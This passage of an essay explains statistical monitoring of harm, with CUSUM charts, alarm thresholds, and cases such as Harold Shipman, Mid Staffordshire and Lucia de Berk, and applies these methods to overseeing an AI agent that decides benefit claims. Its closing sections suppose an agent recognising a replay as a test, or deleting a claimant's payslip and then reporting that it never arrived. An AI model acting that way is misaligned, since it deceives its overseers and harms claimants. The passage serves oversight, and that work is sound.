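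The supplier can avoid the worst case by estimating how often harm begins. It can then calculate, for each deployment, the probability that harm has already started. Halme and Koivunen report that raising an alarm whenever this probability passes 90% keeps the false discovery rate below 10%, averaged over the assumed starting times. The estimate is the weak point, because few operators have enough past failures to base one on.

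### The English regulator's 200,000 charts

The English hospital regulator faced this problem on a much larger scale. It charted about 1,200 groups of patients in each of 160 trusts, although it merged some of the smallest groups. Spiegelhalter and colleagues, some of whom worked for the regulator, describe how it set the alarm.

Each quarter's deaths became a score z, the number of standard deviations above expectation. The charts were designed to detect a rise of two standard deviations, so each quarter added 2(z − 1) to the running total, again with a floor at zero. Such charts had commonly used thresholds of 3 for an alert and 5 for an alarm. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a single hospital with ordinary results would reach 3 only about once in 100 quarters and 5 about once in 760. But 200,000 charts would produce about 2,000 false alerts and 260 false alarms every quarter.

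The regulator couldn't avoid every false alarm and expected many real problems, so it accepted some false alarms. It converted each CUSUM into a p-value and used a false discovery rate procedure to keep false positives below 10% of all alarms. But the threshold then changed with the data, so a trust with the same results in two consecutive quarters could cross it in the first and not in the second. Spiegelhalter and colleagues found this hard to justify to a general audience. The calculated thresholds were usually near p = 0.001, so the regulator fixed the threshold there.

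The system generated about 30 alerts a quarter, which staff checked for recording problems and differences in case mix before deciding whether to contact the trust. Probably more than 10% of these alerts were false. The 10% was a target for the calculation, and a fixed threshold no longer guarantees it. A 10% rate would mean three false alerts a quarter, and at p = 0.001 only about 3,000 independent charts would produce that many by chance.

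For stroke deaths at Mid Staffordshire, a CUSUM threshold of 5 would have raised the alarm two quarters later than a threshold of 3. Spiegelhalter and colleagues charted 12 quarters, from April 2005 to March 2008, for 147 hospital trusts. Mid Staffordshire's deaths were about as expected until the tenth quarter, July to September 2007, when they rose sharply. The CUSUM passed 3 in that quarter and 5 in the twelfth, January to March 2008.

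A threshold of 3 would have given a warning about six months earlier than a threshold of 5. But it would also have produced one or two false warnings a quarter among the other trusts for strokes alone, compared with about one every five quarters at 5. A regulator could have checked every warning at 3 if it monitored only strokes, but not if it monitored 1,200 groups of patients. The trust had also triggered alerts for other conditions since the middle of 2007, and the regulator began its investigation in March 2008, at about the time the stroke chart passed 5.

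### Choosing the threshold from costs

An operator can choose h by comparing the cost of investigating false alarms with the cost of harm during the delay. Suppose the agency puts the cost of a wrong decision at £500, counting the claimant's losses as well as its own. If the odds of error double, about 0.098 extra wrong decisions occur per audited case, since each audited case represents ten claims. The harm therefore costs £49 per audited case, or £4,900 a day. An investigation costs £20,000, and the agency guesses that harm of this kind begins once every four years.

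| Threshold h | False alarms, cost per year | Harm before the alarm, cost per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £94,000 | £7,000 | £101,000 |
| 4.5 | £18,000 | £11,000 | £29,000 |
| 6 | £4,000 | £16,000 | £20,000 |
| 7.5 | £1,000 | £21,000 | £22,000 |

The cheapest threshold is close to

h = log(0.0000114 × C × M / k)

where C is the cost of an investigation, M is the average number of audited cases before harm begins, and k is the cost of harm per audited case. The constant is the product of the chart's average fall in normal work and its average rise under harm (0.00302 × 0.00377), so another chart would have a different one. With C = £20,000, M = 100,000 and k = £49, the answer is about 6.1.

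Nobody knows these inputs precisely, but the best threshold depends on them through a logarithm, so moderate errors change it little. If the agency's estimate of any one input is off by a factor of two, the best threshold moves by only 0.7. If the true cost of a wrong decision is £5,000, it falls to about 3.8.

The size of the rise matters more. If harm raises the odds by only a fifth, a threshold of 6 costs about £56,000 a year and a threshold of 4.5 about £38,000, because the long delay at the higher threshold costs more than is saved on investigations. An agency that worries mostly about slow, slight harm should set a lower threshold than the table suggests, and accept more investigations.

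The same reasoning lets the operator derive a false discovery rate from its own costs instead of using the conventional 10%. Raising h by one unit adds about 265 cases to the detection delay. At the cheapest threshold, the number of false alarms per true alarm is about the cost of the harm done over those extra cases divided by the cost of an investigation. For a doubling, that is £13,000 / £20,000, or about two false alarms for every three true ones, which is a false discovery rate of about 40%. This ratio doesn't depend on how often harm begins. If harm began once in 50 years instead of once in four, the best threshold would rise to about 8.7, and true and false alarms would become rarer in about the same proportion.

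The best threshold also doesn't depend on the number of deployments, as long as the losses from false alarms and from delay add up across deployments. A supplier with 100 deployments has 100 times the false alarms but also 100 times the harm to prevent. It has a reason to raise h only if it has too few investigators to handle the alarms, or if staff who have seen too many false ones stop taking them seriously. Both can happen, and the supplier can allow for them by giving each false alarm more weight when it chooses h.

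Albert Shiryaev formalized this trade-off in the 1960s. Halme and Koivunen state his criterion as the probability of a false alarm plus a constant times the average delay, where the constant expresses how much each case of delay matters. If harm that hasn't yet begun is equally likely to begin at each case, the best rule is to raise the alarm when the probability that it has begun passes a fixed level.

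A fixed penalty for each case of delay may be too low for harm that builds on itself. A family whose claim the agent wrongly refuses in March may miss the rent in April and lose its home in the summer, so a six-month delay can do much more than twice the damage of a three-month one. For harm that grows exponentially with delay, Halme and Koivunen describe a modified CUSUM that adds a small constant to the total at every case. The operator again sets the threshold to give a chosen interval between false alarms.

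## What the methods would have found in Harold Shipman's practice

Harold Shipman's record is a rare chance to test these methods on real harm, because a public inquiry later reviewed his patients' deaths one by one and decided which were killings. Researchers can run a chart over the same years, see when it would have raised an alarm, and count how many people died afterwards.

Shipman became a family doctor in Todmorden, in the north of England, in 1974. His partnership there ended the next year because he was writing prescriptions in patients' names for pethidine, an opioid painkiller he was taking himself. In 1977 he joined a group practice in Hyde, near Manchester. According to the Shipman Inquiry's *Sixth Report*, he left in January 1992 to set up alone in the same town and worked there until his arrest in September 1998. His patients moved with him. He was caught after a dead patient's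 daughter told the police about a forged will that left him her mother's estate.

The Shipman Inquiry found that Harold Shipman had killed at least 215 patients over 24 years. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) puts the number of probable further victims at 45. Most of the dead were older women. Shipman typically injected them with diamorphine (medical heroin) at home and then signed the death certificate himself, often giving heart disease, a stroke or old age as the cause. One victim was an 81-year-old with a bad chest, whose family found her dead on the sofa in a cold January. The inquiry concluded 16 years later that Shipman had killed her.

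The official checks on deaths, which included registration, cremation forms and coroners, neither deterred Shipman nor detected the killings. They relied heavily on the doctor's own account of why the patient had died. But Shipman couldn't hide the deaths, and each one needed a signed certificate, so the number of certificates was accurate even though much of what he wrote on them was false.

### Counting the certificates

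After the trial, the Chief Medical Officer for England asked Richard Baker, a professor at the University of Leicester, to audit Shipman's whole career. Baker traced the death certificates Shipman had signed and compared them with those signed by other local doctors in the same period (*Harold Shipman's clinical practice 1974–1998*, 2001). He used the number of patients registered with each doctor to calculate rates by age and sex.

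Shipman signed 521 death certificates, 499 of them in Hyde. None of the six comparison doctors in Hyde signed more than 210. Baker estimated that Shipman signed 297 more than expected in total, and 236 more than expected for deaths at home or on practice premises (95% confidence interval 198 to 277). The excess was largest among women of 75 and over, and was already visible in the first few years of his career.

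Baker thought 236 was the best estimate of the number of deaths that should cause concern, because it agreed with what he found in the patients' records. Shipman signed 324 death certificates between 1985 and 1998, and a clinical record or cremation form survived for 288 of them. Baker rated 166 of these 288 deaths as highly suspicious and 43 as moderately suspicious, a total of 209, compared with an excess of 199 home deaths over the same years. The two figures aren't fully independent, because a death at home also made a case more suspicious, but Baker's ratings also used other evidence, such as whether the stated cause fitted the patient's medical history and whether Shipman was present at the death.

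The inquiry later counted the killings by a different method. It found 215 confirmed killings, or 260 including probable ones, and both totals fall inside Baker's interval. For patients over 64, Spiegelhalter and Best estimate an excess of 175 deaths among women and 49 among men, almost exactly the number of confirmed victims of that age.

This accuracy is impressive for a calculation that examined no individual death, and it shows that the local doctors were a good baseline. But Baker had data from Shipman's whole career, and an estimate that was accurate after 24 years could still have been too uncertain to act on after five. The estimate also can't identify which of the 521 deaths make up the 236.

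### An alarm in 1985 or in 1997

In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003) applied Wald's sequential test to deaths among Shipman's patients aged 65 and over from 1979 to 1997, to find out when monitoring would have detected him. With reasonable boundaries, the test would have raised an alarm in 1985 or 1997, depending on the data source and the comparator.

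The woman on the sofa died in January 1986, and Spiegelhalter and Best count her as the 65th of the 260 confirmed and probable victims. About 195 of them therefore died after the earlier alarm would have sounded. The later alarm would have come at most 20 months before Shipman's arrest.

The early alarm came from comparing the death certificates Shipman signed with those signed by local doctors. The late alarm very probably came from a second set of figures in Baker's audit, which covered everyone registered with Shipman, regardless of who treated them or signed the certificate. These figures begin in 1987, too late to have produced an alarm in 1985. Baker calculated the expected deaths from rates in the local district, in similar districts, and in England and Wales. By this method, the excess up to 1998 was only 98 deaths among women, and there were 12 fewer deaths than expected among men.

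Simple arithmetic shows how the choice of source could delay detection by so many years. If 297 of the 521 certificates were excess, Shipman would normally have signed 224 over his career, or about ten a year. Deaths from all causes on his list would normally number about 40 a year. Suppose he kills ten patients a year, and the monitor tests for a doubled death rate. For yearly counts, such a test adds log 2, or 0.69, for each death and subtracts the expected number of deaths.

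| | Certificates he signed | All deaths on his list |
|---|---|---|
| Expected in a normal year | 10 | 40 |
| With ten killings | 20 | 50 |
| Rise | 100% | 25% |
| Average change in the test's total per year | +3.9 | −5.3 |

The total rises quickly when the test uses the certificates. When it uses all deaths, the total falls despite the same ten killings, and would rise only if he killed about 18 people a year. Thomas (2003), in *Could maths have caught Shipman?*, puts his excess deaths at about ten a year in the early 1990s and nearly 40 by 1998. A test on all deaths would therefore have responded only near the end of his career. The table illustrates the mechanism but does not reproduce the published result, because the published test used only older patients and different boundaries.

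The comparator probably lengthened the delay. Shipman was killing men as well as women, yet 12 fewer of his male patients died than expected, which suggests that the expected number was too high for the people on his list. An expected number that is too high hides killings among women as well.

There are good reasons to treat the 1985 date with caution. Spiegelhalter and Best call Shipman detectable then "only theoretically", because nobody had usable data on the death rates of individual doctors' patients. The choice of what to count also relied on hindsight. The trial had shown that Shipman killed older people, mostly at home, so it was natural to count home deaths among older people. A statistician in 1979 would have had no reason to prefer these to hospital deaths, deaths from cancer, or deaths soon after a new prescription. Monitoring all of them would have meant more charts and more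 false alarms.

Counts of certificates also vary between doctors for innocent reasons. *An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates* (Billett, Kendall and Old, 2005) found between 10 and 21 certificates per 1,000 registered patients in a year among five doctors in West Sussex. The number depends on how partners share patients, who covers nights and weekends, and whether a doctor looks after a care home. Nobody knows how many harmless doctors would have crossed the same boundaries as Shipman if a regulator had applied that test to all 27,000 or more family doctors in England and Wales.

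### Shipman among 1,009 doctors

The inquiry commissioned research on this problem from Paul Aylin, Nicky Best, Alex Bottle and Clare Marshall at Imperial College London. Their study, *Following Shipman* (2003), used yearly deaths from 1993 to 1999 in five English health authorities. They linked the national death register to general practices' patient lists, according to Digital Health's *Data Improvements Essential to Make GP Monitoring Work* (2003).

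The data were poor. The researchers could adjust for age only in three broad bands (up to 64, 65 to 74, and 75 or over) and couldn't adjust for sex. Even after this adjustment, death rates varied more than thirtyfold between doctors. Only about 37% of the doctors and 12% of the practices had records good enough to monitor.

Since so much of this variation had nothing to do with the quality of care, Aylin and colleagues allowed for overdispersion. With this allowance, one standard deviation was about six deaths a year for a single doctor and 13 for a practice. They then ran a CUSUM for each doctor. If z is the number of standard deviations by which a year's deaths exceed expectation, and the chart's purpose is to detect a rise of k standard deviations, each year adds

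k × (z − k/2)

For k = 2 this is 2(z − 1), the English hospital regulator's rule.

Thomas gives Shipman's excess in the early 1990s as 1.7 standard deviations. On the chart for k = 2, that would add an average of 1.4 a year to the running total, which would pass a threshold of 3 in the third year, after about 30 killings. By 1998 his excess was 6.6 standard deviations, which would add 11 in one year. A doctor who killed five patients a year would be less than one standard deviation above normal, so the total would tend to fall back to zero however long the killing went on.

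In some later accounts, 12 of the 1,009 doctors triggered an alarm, and in others 3.3% did, or about 33. Both figures are correct because the researchers tried several settings.

| Rise the chart was designed to detect | Threshold | Doctors who triggered an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 3 | 33 |
| 2 standard deviations | 5 | about 23 |
| 4 standard deviations | 3 | 12 |

The paper's summary gives 33, including Shipman. The figure of 12 comes from the least sensitive setting, which counts a year towards an alarm only if deaths are more than two standard deviations above expectation. Spiegelhalter and Best used this setting for their chart of the study, and Billett and colleagues also cite it.

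Shipman killed at least 142 people in those years, but he was not the most extreme doctor in the data. Investigators looked into the other 11 doctors on the shorter list and found no cause for concern, mainly because these doctors had many patients in nursing homes.

For the setting that produced 33 alarms, Aylin and colleagues estimated a 97% chance of successful detection and a 5% false-alarm rate. The 33 alarms need not contradict that false-alarm rate, because it covers only alarms that arise by chance when a doctor's death rate is normal under the model. The patients of a doctor who looks after three nursing homes really do die at a higher rate, and the model had no information about nursing homes. An alarm about that doctor could be statistically correct even though the doctor had murdered no one.

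If the same proportions held for all 27,000 doctors, the most sensitive setting would have flagged about 880 of them and the least sensitive about 320. Shipman would have been on both lists, but his position would not have distinguished him from the other doctors on them.

The chance of detection also depends on how long the monitoring lasts. For a doctor who killed ten patients a year, the estimated chance of an alarm within seven years, or 70 deaths, was between 82% and 97%, depending on the threshold. In 2004 Britain began registering patients with practices instead of individual doctors, which made it impossible to monitor individual doctors in this way. Ten extra deaths a year are 1.7 standard deviations for one doctor but only about 0.8 for a practice, so the estimated chance of an alarm within seven years falls to between 41% and 75%.

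### Practices in Northern Ireland and Scotland

Investigators in a Northern Ireland pilot had already tried monitoring whole practices. They added up each practice's deaths over the five years from 1996 to 2000, adjusted them for case mix, and plotted them on a Shewhart-type chart with limits at three standard deviations. Chance alone would put about one practice in 700 above the upper limit, but 15.8% were above it, more than a hundred times as many. The investigators worked openly with the practices and concluded that unmeasured differences between patients explained every excess.

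So many alarms are strong evidence of overdispersion, and they would make it hard to find a killer. The data contained no known murderer, so the pilot could not measure how often its charts would catch one. It also left out the 22.5% of practices that had merged or split during the five years.

When health officials tried to adapt the Northern Ireland system for Scotland, they began to doubt that it would work. A team from the University of Dundee and the Scottish health service therefore tested it by simulation in 2008. They created 75 simulated practices with 5,400 patients each and gave them the death rates of real Scottish practices, including the variation that remained after adjusting for age, sex and poverty. They then added five or ten killings a year to one practice for three years, and repeated the simulation 1,000 times.

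The team stopped at three years because doctors move. Of 1,049 Scottish practices, 85% had been open for ten years, but only 16% had kept all the same doctors for that long, and only 40% had done so for three years. The team assumed that a murderer who knew about the monitoring would change practice to escape it. Shipman had less reason to move because he was not being monitored.

The first figure in each range below is for a killer in a practice with naturally low mortality (at the lower quartile), and the second is for a killer in a practice with naturally high mortality (at the upper quartile). The last column gives the share of 998 real practices that triggered an alarm when the team applied the same charts to patients' deaths outside institutions.

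| Chart | Ten killings a year, counting home deaths | Ten a year, all deaths | Five a year, home deaths | Five a year, all deaths | Real practices with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, most sensitive | 95–100% | 53–95% | 44–96% | 27–86% | 28% |
| CUSUM, least sensitive | 85–99% | 42–92% | 25–88% | 19–79% | 15% |
| Shewhart, 99% limits | 55–100% | 2–76% | 2–79% | 0–39% | 0.6% |
| EWMA, most sensitive | 69–74% | 15–36% | 35–61% | 4–27% | 29% |

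Home deaths are again the better count to monitor. A practice of this size would normally have about 16 deaths a year outside institutions and 59 in all, so ten killings a year would raise home deaths by 62% but total deaths by only 17%. At that rate, even the less sensitive CUSUM usually raises an alarm when applied to home deaths.

If a doctor kills five patients a year, detection depends mostly on how healthy the practice's patients are. In a practice with unusually healthy patients, the killings may only bring the death rate up to the average, and even the most sensitive CUSUM misses more than half of such cases. In a practice with unusually frail patients, the same killings almost always cause an alarm, but many such practices would cause one without any killings.

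The CUSUM's sensitivity would also have led to many investigations, covering 149 or 282 of the 998 real practices at its two extreme settings. The Shewhart chart with 99% limits flagged only six, but could miss nearly half of murderers even at ten home killings a year.

The Scottish team concluded that mortality monitoring could at best catch a prolific killer whom every other check had missed. They thought that a system that needs 30 or more murders to raise an alarm isn't meaningfully effective, and that reform of death certificates and coroners should come first. They also feared that years of false alarms would lead people to ignore the rare true one.

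A commentary in the same journal replied that 30 deaths would still have been far better than 200. It compared mortality monitoring to a hospital temperature chart, which nurses keep even though it misses many infections, and argued that the main purpose should be to improve care. The point about 30 deaths fairly answers the claim that a backstop is worthless. The argument about improving care is weaker, because there was little evidence that monitoring deaths in general practice improved it. It also doesn't resolve the practical conflict between catching a murderer and improving care. A search for a murderer has to be confidential so that the suspect can't destroy evidence, but improving care needs the doctors' cooperation.

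### What happened to the inquiry's recommendation

The Shipman Inquiry had been more hopeful in its fifth report, in December 2004. It recommended that the Department of Health lead the development of a national system to monitor the death rates of family doctors' patients, with a consistent and objective way to investigate any doctor whose rate was above the norm. It also wanted every practice to keep a register of deaths, and local health bodies to review dead patients' records, at least for doctors who gave cause for concern. Having people investigate high death rates partly answers the objection about false alarms.

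The government carried out part of this. The UK Government's *Safeguarding Patients* (2007) describes a new Primary Care Mortality Database that linked deaths to practices. Local health staff could consult it if they signed a confidentiality declaration. But the government doubted that practice-level death rates would be much use on their own, and cited the harmless explanations that the Northern Ireland pilot had found. It agreed in principle that practices should keep death registers, and promised to explore the use of mortality data further. It put more trust in clinical governance arrangements, and thought it highly unlikely that such abuses could have gone on for so long if these had existed at the time.

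By 2008 the government had still not funded a full research programme on monitoring deaths in general practice. The method did better in hospitals, where it had more data, because a hospital trust has far more patients than a family doctor and much better records of what was wrong with them. Imperial College's alerts for hospital trusts use the same type of CUSUM and, according to *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, grew out of work for the inquiry into heart surgery at Bristol.

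### The warning of March 1998

Dr Reynolds, who worked at a neighbouring practice, noticed the excess deaths without a chart. In March 1998, before Shipman's arrest, she told the coroner that an unusual number of his patients seemed to be dying. She had discussed it with her partners, and a local undertaker had independently become suspicious. The coroner asked the police to investigate in confidence. They reviewed some clinical records and found nothing to support the concern. Shipman went on working, and the patient whose will he forged died in June.

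An alarm in 1985 would therefore have saved lives only if it had led to a better investigation than the one in 1998. Records that Shipman had written himself were unreliable evidence. Baker later found a small number of backdated entries in Shipman's computer system and couldn't judge whether the paper notes were genuine.

The cremation forms held stronger evidence. Compared with other local doctors' patients, Shipman's more often died in the afternoon and within half an hour of falling ill. He was more often present at the death, and relatives or carers were less often there. In a single case, each of these facts has an innocent explanation, so an investigator had to compare many forms from several doctors to see the pattern.

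Shipman's case is good evidence that a count of deaths can reveal murder when the killer is prolific and the count is narrow enough. It is much weaker evidence that a national system would have caught him in 1985. The count that gives that date was chosen with knowledge of how he killed, and no one has established how many innocent doctors it would also have flagged. None of these charts would have been much help in detecting a doctor who killed two or three patients a year.

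## Investigating an alarm

Suppose the agency's chart crosses its threshold of 4.5. In the seven working days since the chart's total was last zero, the auditors have found 17 wrong decisions out of 700, when they expected seven. In medicine, the usual advice is to check other explanations for an alarm before examining the clinician, which here would mean examining the agent last.

| Check | What the agency looks at | What a clean result rules out |
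|---|---|---|
| Data | Double entries, a stricter new auditor, a changed definition of "wrong" | An excess that exists only in the records |
| Case mix | The expected risk of recent claims, and kinds of claim that the risk model ignores | Harder claims, as far as the agency can measure difficulty |
| Setting | Forms, scanners, databases, laws and staffing | The known changes around the agent |
| Agent | Fresh audits and comparisons with another version | A fault in this version that the other one lacks |

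Each check depends on the earlier ones. For example, an investigator can't explain why an agent makes too many errors if half of them are duplicate records. The early checks also take little effort and can be done without accusing anyone. An investigator who starts with a suspect tends to interpret everything else in terms of that suspicion. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Royal Statistical Society, describes a well-documented tendency to blame bad outcomes on bad people and overlook bad circumstances.

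### An explanation has to be large enough

Changing one wrong decision to a right one lowers the CUSUM by log 2, or 0.69. The agency's total is 4.8, so one correction would bring it down to 4.1, which is below the threshold. That would not by itself justify closing the case, because the outcomes would still be about 60 times as probable with doubled odds of error as with normal odds. Four corrections would bring the total down to 2.0, which is weak evidence. The auditors should also reread a sample of the decisions they marked as right, because rechecking only the errors can lower the total but never raise it.

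An organisation can use the early checks to avoid scrutiny. Mid Staffordshire repeatedly attributed its mortality alerts to coding, the way hospitals record diagnoses. According to Spiegelhalter and colleagues, the regulator's investigation eventually found sustained excess mortality and many organisational failures. Anyone who offers an innocent explanation should have to show, by a set date, how much of the excess it accounts for.

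The date is the most useful clue for identifying a change in the setting. The point where the CUSUM last left zero is its best estimate of when the trouble began, give or take some days. Green and colleagues describe a neonatal ward in England where a rise in deaths had aroused suspicion of misconduct. A medical statistician worked out when the rise began, and a neonatologist recognised that as the date the ward switched to a new supplier of milk formula. In Toronto, a nurse came under suspicion before anyone discovered that new artificial latex in feeding tubes and bottles could have been responsible. An operator that changes its software every day will always find some change near the right date, so it needs to test the match by reversing the change.

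### Five doctors in West Sussex

Besides Shipman, 11 doctors triggered alarms on the least sensitive chart, and five of them worked in West Sussex. Billett and colleagues examined the year in which each of the five doctors' charts crossed the threshold. They first improved the case-mix adjustment by using five-year age bands and adding sex. The five doctors' death rates were still 45% to 139% above the county average. In all, 257 of their patients had died, about 110 more than expected.

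The next step was to check where the patients had died. Nursing homes and private hospitals accounted for 37% of the deaths, compared with 22% in the county as a whole. Doctors with a larger share of their patients' deaths in these places tended to have higher death rates, with a correlation of 0.95, though that is based on only five doctors. For one doctor, only 5 of 50 deaths were in these places, below the county share, but another 27 were in residential homes. This fits Billett and colleagues' broader conclusion that these doctors had unusually many care-home residents on their lists.

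The same figures make it unlikely that any of the five doctors was killing patients at home, as Shipman did. Only 23 of the 257 deaths happened at home or elsewhere outside hospitals, hospices and care homes. For each doctor, the number of such deaths was less than half the excess, so murders at home could not have explained the alarms.

Two experienced local doctors then read the records of 153 patients and said whether they would have signed the death certificate. In 39 cases neither was sure. Only 23% of these patients had a medical history that made the stated cause of death likely, compared with 84% of the others. Just one of the 39 records had adequate information about the final illness, so this difference could not show whether the deaths were suspicious. Billett and colleagues found no evidence of poor practice, but the reviewers knew whose records they were reading and why, and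 had no records from ordinary doctors for comparison.

Mohammed, Rathbone and colleagues (2004) also investigated doctors whose patients had high death rates, in *An investigation into general practitioners associated with high patient mortality*. According to Billett and colleagues, that study also linked the high rates to nursing homes.

Tracing the alarm to deaths in nursing homes doesn't show that the residents were safe. Billett and colleagues point out that care in nursing homes can be poor, and that nobody knew how many deaths to expect there because the patient register didn't record who lived in one. Similarly, if the agency traces its extra errors to handwritten forms, it will still need to know how many errors to expect from such forms.

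### What hospitals found when they looked

Of 85 alerts between August 2007 and July 2008, staff at the English hospital regulator took up 42 with the hospital trust after an initial screening. In 2009–10, about 30% of the alerts they handled led to an improvement plan, according to Spiegelhalter and colleagues.

*National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) examined the regulator's files on 204 later alerts, from 2011 to 2013. The regulator pursued 154 of them. In 140 cases the trust reported reviewing patients' notes, typically 24 sets.

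| Result, among the 154 alerts pursued | Share |
|---|---|
| The trust found care that it could improve | 69% |
| The trust found coding problems | 50% |
| The trust thought that poor care might have affected outcomes | 25% |
| The trust found nothing to improve, or only an unusual case mix | 13% |
| The trust had an acceptable action plan by the end | 77% |

The 69% is weaker evidence than it seems that the alarms pick out worse hospitals. Reviewers who know about an alarm look for faults, and nobody reviewed notes in the same way at trusts without alarms. Cecil and colleagues mention an earlier study that found avoidable deaths at every hospital it sampled, so two dozen files from almost any hospital might contain something to improve. Trusts with repeated alarms for the same condition also reported poor care less often than trusts with single alarms (52% against 75%), although they should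 have had the most persistent problems. Cecil and colleagues suggest testing the alarms with random audits of notes at hospitals with and without them.

The process was also slow. A median of 15 weeks passed between the threshold being crossed and the letter notifying the trust, and the regulator's case then stayed open for a median of 23 weeks.

### Open or confidential

An open investigation can draw on what the staff know. Billett and colleagues tested the nursing-home explanation because local knowledge suggested it, and a doctor who doesn't fear punishment can say which nursing homes the practice looks after. But if somebody may be harming patients on purpose, an open investigation gives that person time to alter records and gives colleagues a theory that can bias their memories. An investigator working in secret can't ask the suspect for an innocent explanation, and may have to rely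 on the suspect's own notes, as the police did with Shipman in March 1998.

It seems sensible to routinely and openly check the data, case mix and setting after every alarm, and to investigate confidentially only when specific evidence points to a person. If the alarm concerns an AI agent, the agency can be open with its staff while keeping its plans off any system the agent can read.

The investigators should also be independent. Green and colleagues warn that hospital managers may find a "bad apple" easier to accept than a mistake in their own staffing decisions. A company that sells an agent has the opposite temptation, to blame the customer's data rather than the agent.

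### Eight incidents out of eight

In 2003 a Dutch court sentenced Lucia de Berk, a children's nurse, to life imprisonment for four murders and three attempted murders. People at the hospital were already gossiping about her when a child in her care died suddenly. Officials then looked for other suspicious incidents during her shifts. At one hospital she had worked 142 of 1,029 shifts, and all eight recorded incidents had occurred on them. Henk Elffers, a law psychologist who served as the court's statistician, combined this with figures from two wards at another hospital and put the probability of such a coincidence at 1 in 342 million. A court acquitted her after a retrial in 2010.

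The investigators in the Lucia de Berk case started with the suspect and collected the data afterwards. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2010) recount in *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)* that the investigators discarded incidents outside her shifts and relied heavily on the memories of people who knew what they were looking for. The ward had even more incidents two years earlier, under a different name, than in the period when the hospital believed they had surged. The director had not told the investigators this.

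The calculation was also flawed. Elffers multiplied the probabilities from the three wards, which penalises anyone who works in several places. By this method, a nurse with average results on 20 wards would get a figure of about one in a million. He also assumed that every nurse had the same chance of an incident on every shift. When Gill and colleagues pooled the wards, they had 14 incidents where they would expect about three. The probability of that is 1 in 3.8 million if all nurses have the same rate, but 1 in 49 if the rates vary as in their model. Under that model, one nurse would have at least double the other's rate in two-thirds of pairs, and nobody had measured whether nurses really differ that much. So 1 in 49 isn't the true figure either, but it shows how much the original figure depended on the untested assumption that all nurses have the same rate.

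Elffers tested the suspicion against de Berk on the same eight incidents that had raised it, a deeper problem that better data and a better model would not have fixed. To correct for this, he multiplied the first hospital's probability, about 1 in 9 million, by the 27 nurses on the ward and got roughly 1 in 330,000. In *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse*, Meester, Collins and colleagues (2008) object that the choice of the ward was arbitrary, since a similar cluster anywhere in the country would also have attracted suspicion. Multiplying by 200,000 nurses instead would give about 1 in 45. Nobody decided beforehand whom to test, so the data can't show which number of nurses is right.

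Even a correct probability only measures how often chance would produce such a cluster. The probability of innocence also depends on how rare serial killers are. Green and colleagues put the prior odds that a given medical professional is a serial killer at around one in millions. So even if a cluster is a million times as probable under murder as under chance, chance could still be the more likely explanation.

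A cluster of deaths or emergencies can also have causes other than chance or murder. At the trial of Jane Bolding, an American nurse, an epidemiologist put the probability of so many cardiac arrests happening by chance at one in 100 trillion. The judge acquitted her, finding that the prosecution had at most placed her at the scene. Green and colleagues treat such clusters as a reason to look for other evidence, such as the forged will and altered records in Shipman's case.

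### Fresh evidence about an agent

The agency can't use its 17 errors as confirmation either. When chance alone pushes the CUSUM to its threshold, the errors leading up to the alarm also occur at about double the usual odds. The data before a false alarm therefore look like the data before a true one, and only later evidence can distinguish them. If the auditors review 300 decisions a day instead of 100, they will have 1,200 new cases in four days, enough for a good chance of confirming a doubling in the odds of error.

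Meanwhile, the agency should keep an exact copy of the suspect version, including the model and its instructions, settings and tools. It should also copy the logs to storage that the agent can't change. If a supplier hosts the model, the contract has to provide for keeping the copy, or the supplier may retire the version before anyone has examined it.

The new audits should be blind. Green and colleagues describe an experiment in which forensic pathologists were more likely to call a child's death a homicide if they read that the child was black and in the care of the mother's boyfriend than if they read that the child was white and in the care of a grandmother. Researchers dispute whether this was bias or a fair use of context. But an investigation would be circular if auditors judged more cases suspicious because they knew the suspect's name. Green and colleagues recommend that one lead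 investigator have all the information and give each specialist only what the task requires.

The effect could easily be large enough to matter. Suppose 0.5% of decisions are clearly wrong and another 2% are borderline. If auditors normally mark a quarter of the borderline ones as wrong, the error rate is 1%. If they hear that the agent is under suspicion and start marking three-quarters of them as wrong, the error rate rises to 2% even though the agent hasn't changed. The agency can prevent this by mixing the suspect version's decisions with those of an earlier version and of caseworkers, all in the same format. Billett and colleagues couldn't practically do this, because the doctors' names appeared throughout the notes.

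The agency can also replay old claims through both the suspect version and an earlier one. Replaying only the 17 errors would bias the comparison against the suspect version, since those claims were selected because it got them wrong. A better sample would be 2,000 claims that auditors selected at random and checked before the suspect version went live. The right answers are already on file, so the comparison takes little staff time.

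Suppose both versions get the same 12 of these claims wrong, the suspect version alone gets another 28 wrong, and the earlier version alone another 8. If the two were equally accurate, the suspect version would be the one in error on 28 or more of the 36 disagreements about once in 1,700 tries by chance. The agency could then combine the old model with the new instructions, or the new model with the old instructions, to find out which part causes the errors.

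If the two versions do equally well on the replayed claims, the cause may be something that has changed since those claims arrived, such as a new form, or something that a replay can't reproduce. For example, if one version asks a claimant for a document that the other never requested, nobody knows how the claimant would have replied. The agent might also recognise the replay as a test. The agency therefore also needs to assign new claims at random between the versions, which makes the two groups comparable even in ways nobody has measured. At 300 audits a day, the agency would need about 15 days to have a good chance of detecting a doubled error rate.

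Most of this is impossible with a doctor. Nobody could have kept a copy of Shipman as he was in 1985, or had another doctor treat the same patient on the same afternoon. Randomly assigning patients to a suspected murderer would also be indefensible. Claimants can defensibly be randomly assigned to a suspect agent only if a caseworker checks its decisions before they take effect, and the auditors can still judge the agent's original decisions.

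These experiments can identify the cause of the harm without showing whether the agent intended it. They might show that the suspect version refuses 4% of valid claims from self-employed people, and that one line in its instructions triggers the refusals. The model could still be pursuing a goal or misreading a form. Concealment would be stronger evidence of intent, for example if the logs showed that the agent had deleted a payslip and then reported that it never arrived. But training that rewarded reports of success might produce such behaviour even if the agent had no further goal.

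Green and colleagues argue that when a careful investigation of a medical professional finds no evidence of wrongdoing, its absence may strongly favour an innocent explanation. That inference depends on knowing what evidence a guilty person would probably leave. Nobody has a comparable record of past cases for AI agents, so finding no concealment would not settle whether an agent caused the harm.

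### What to do in the meantime

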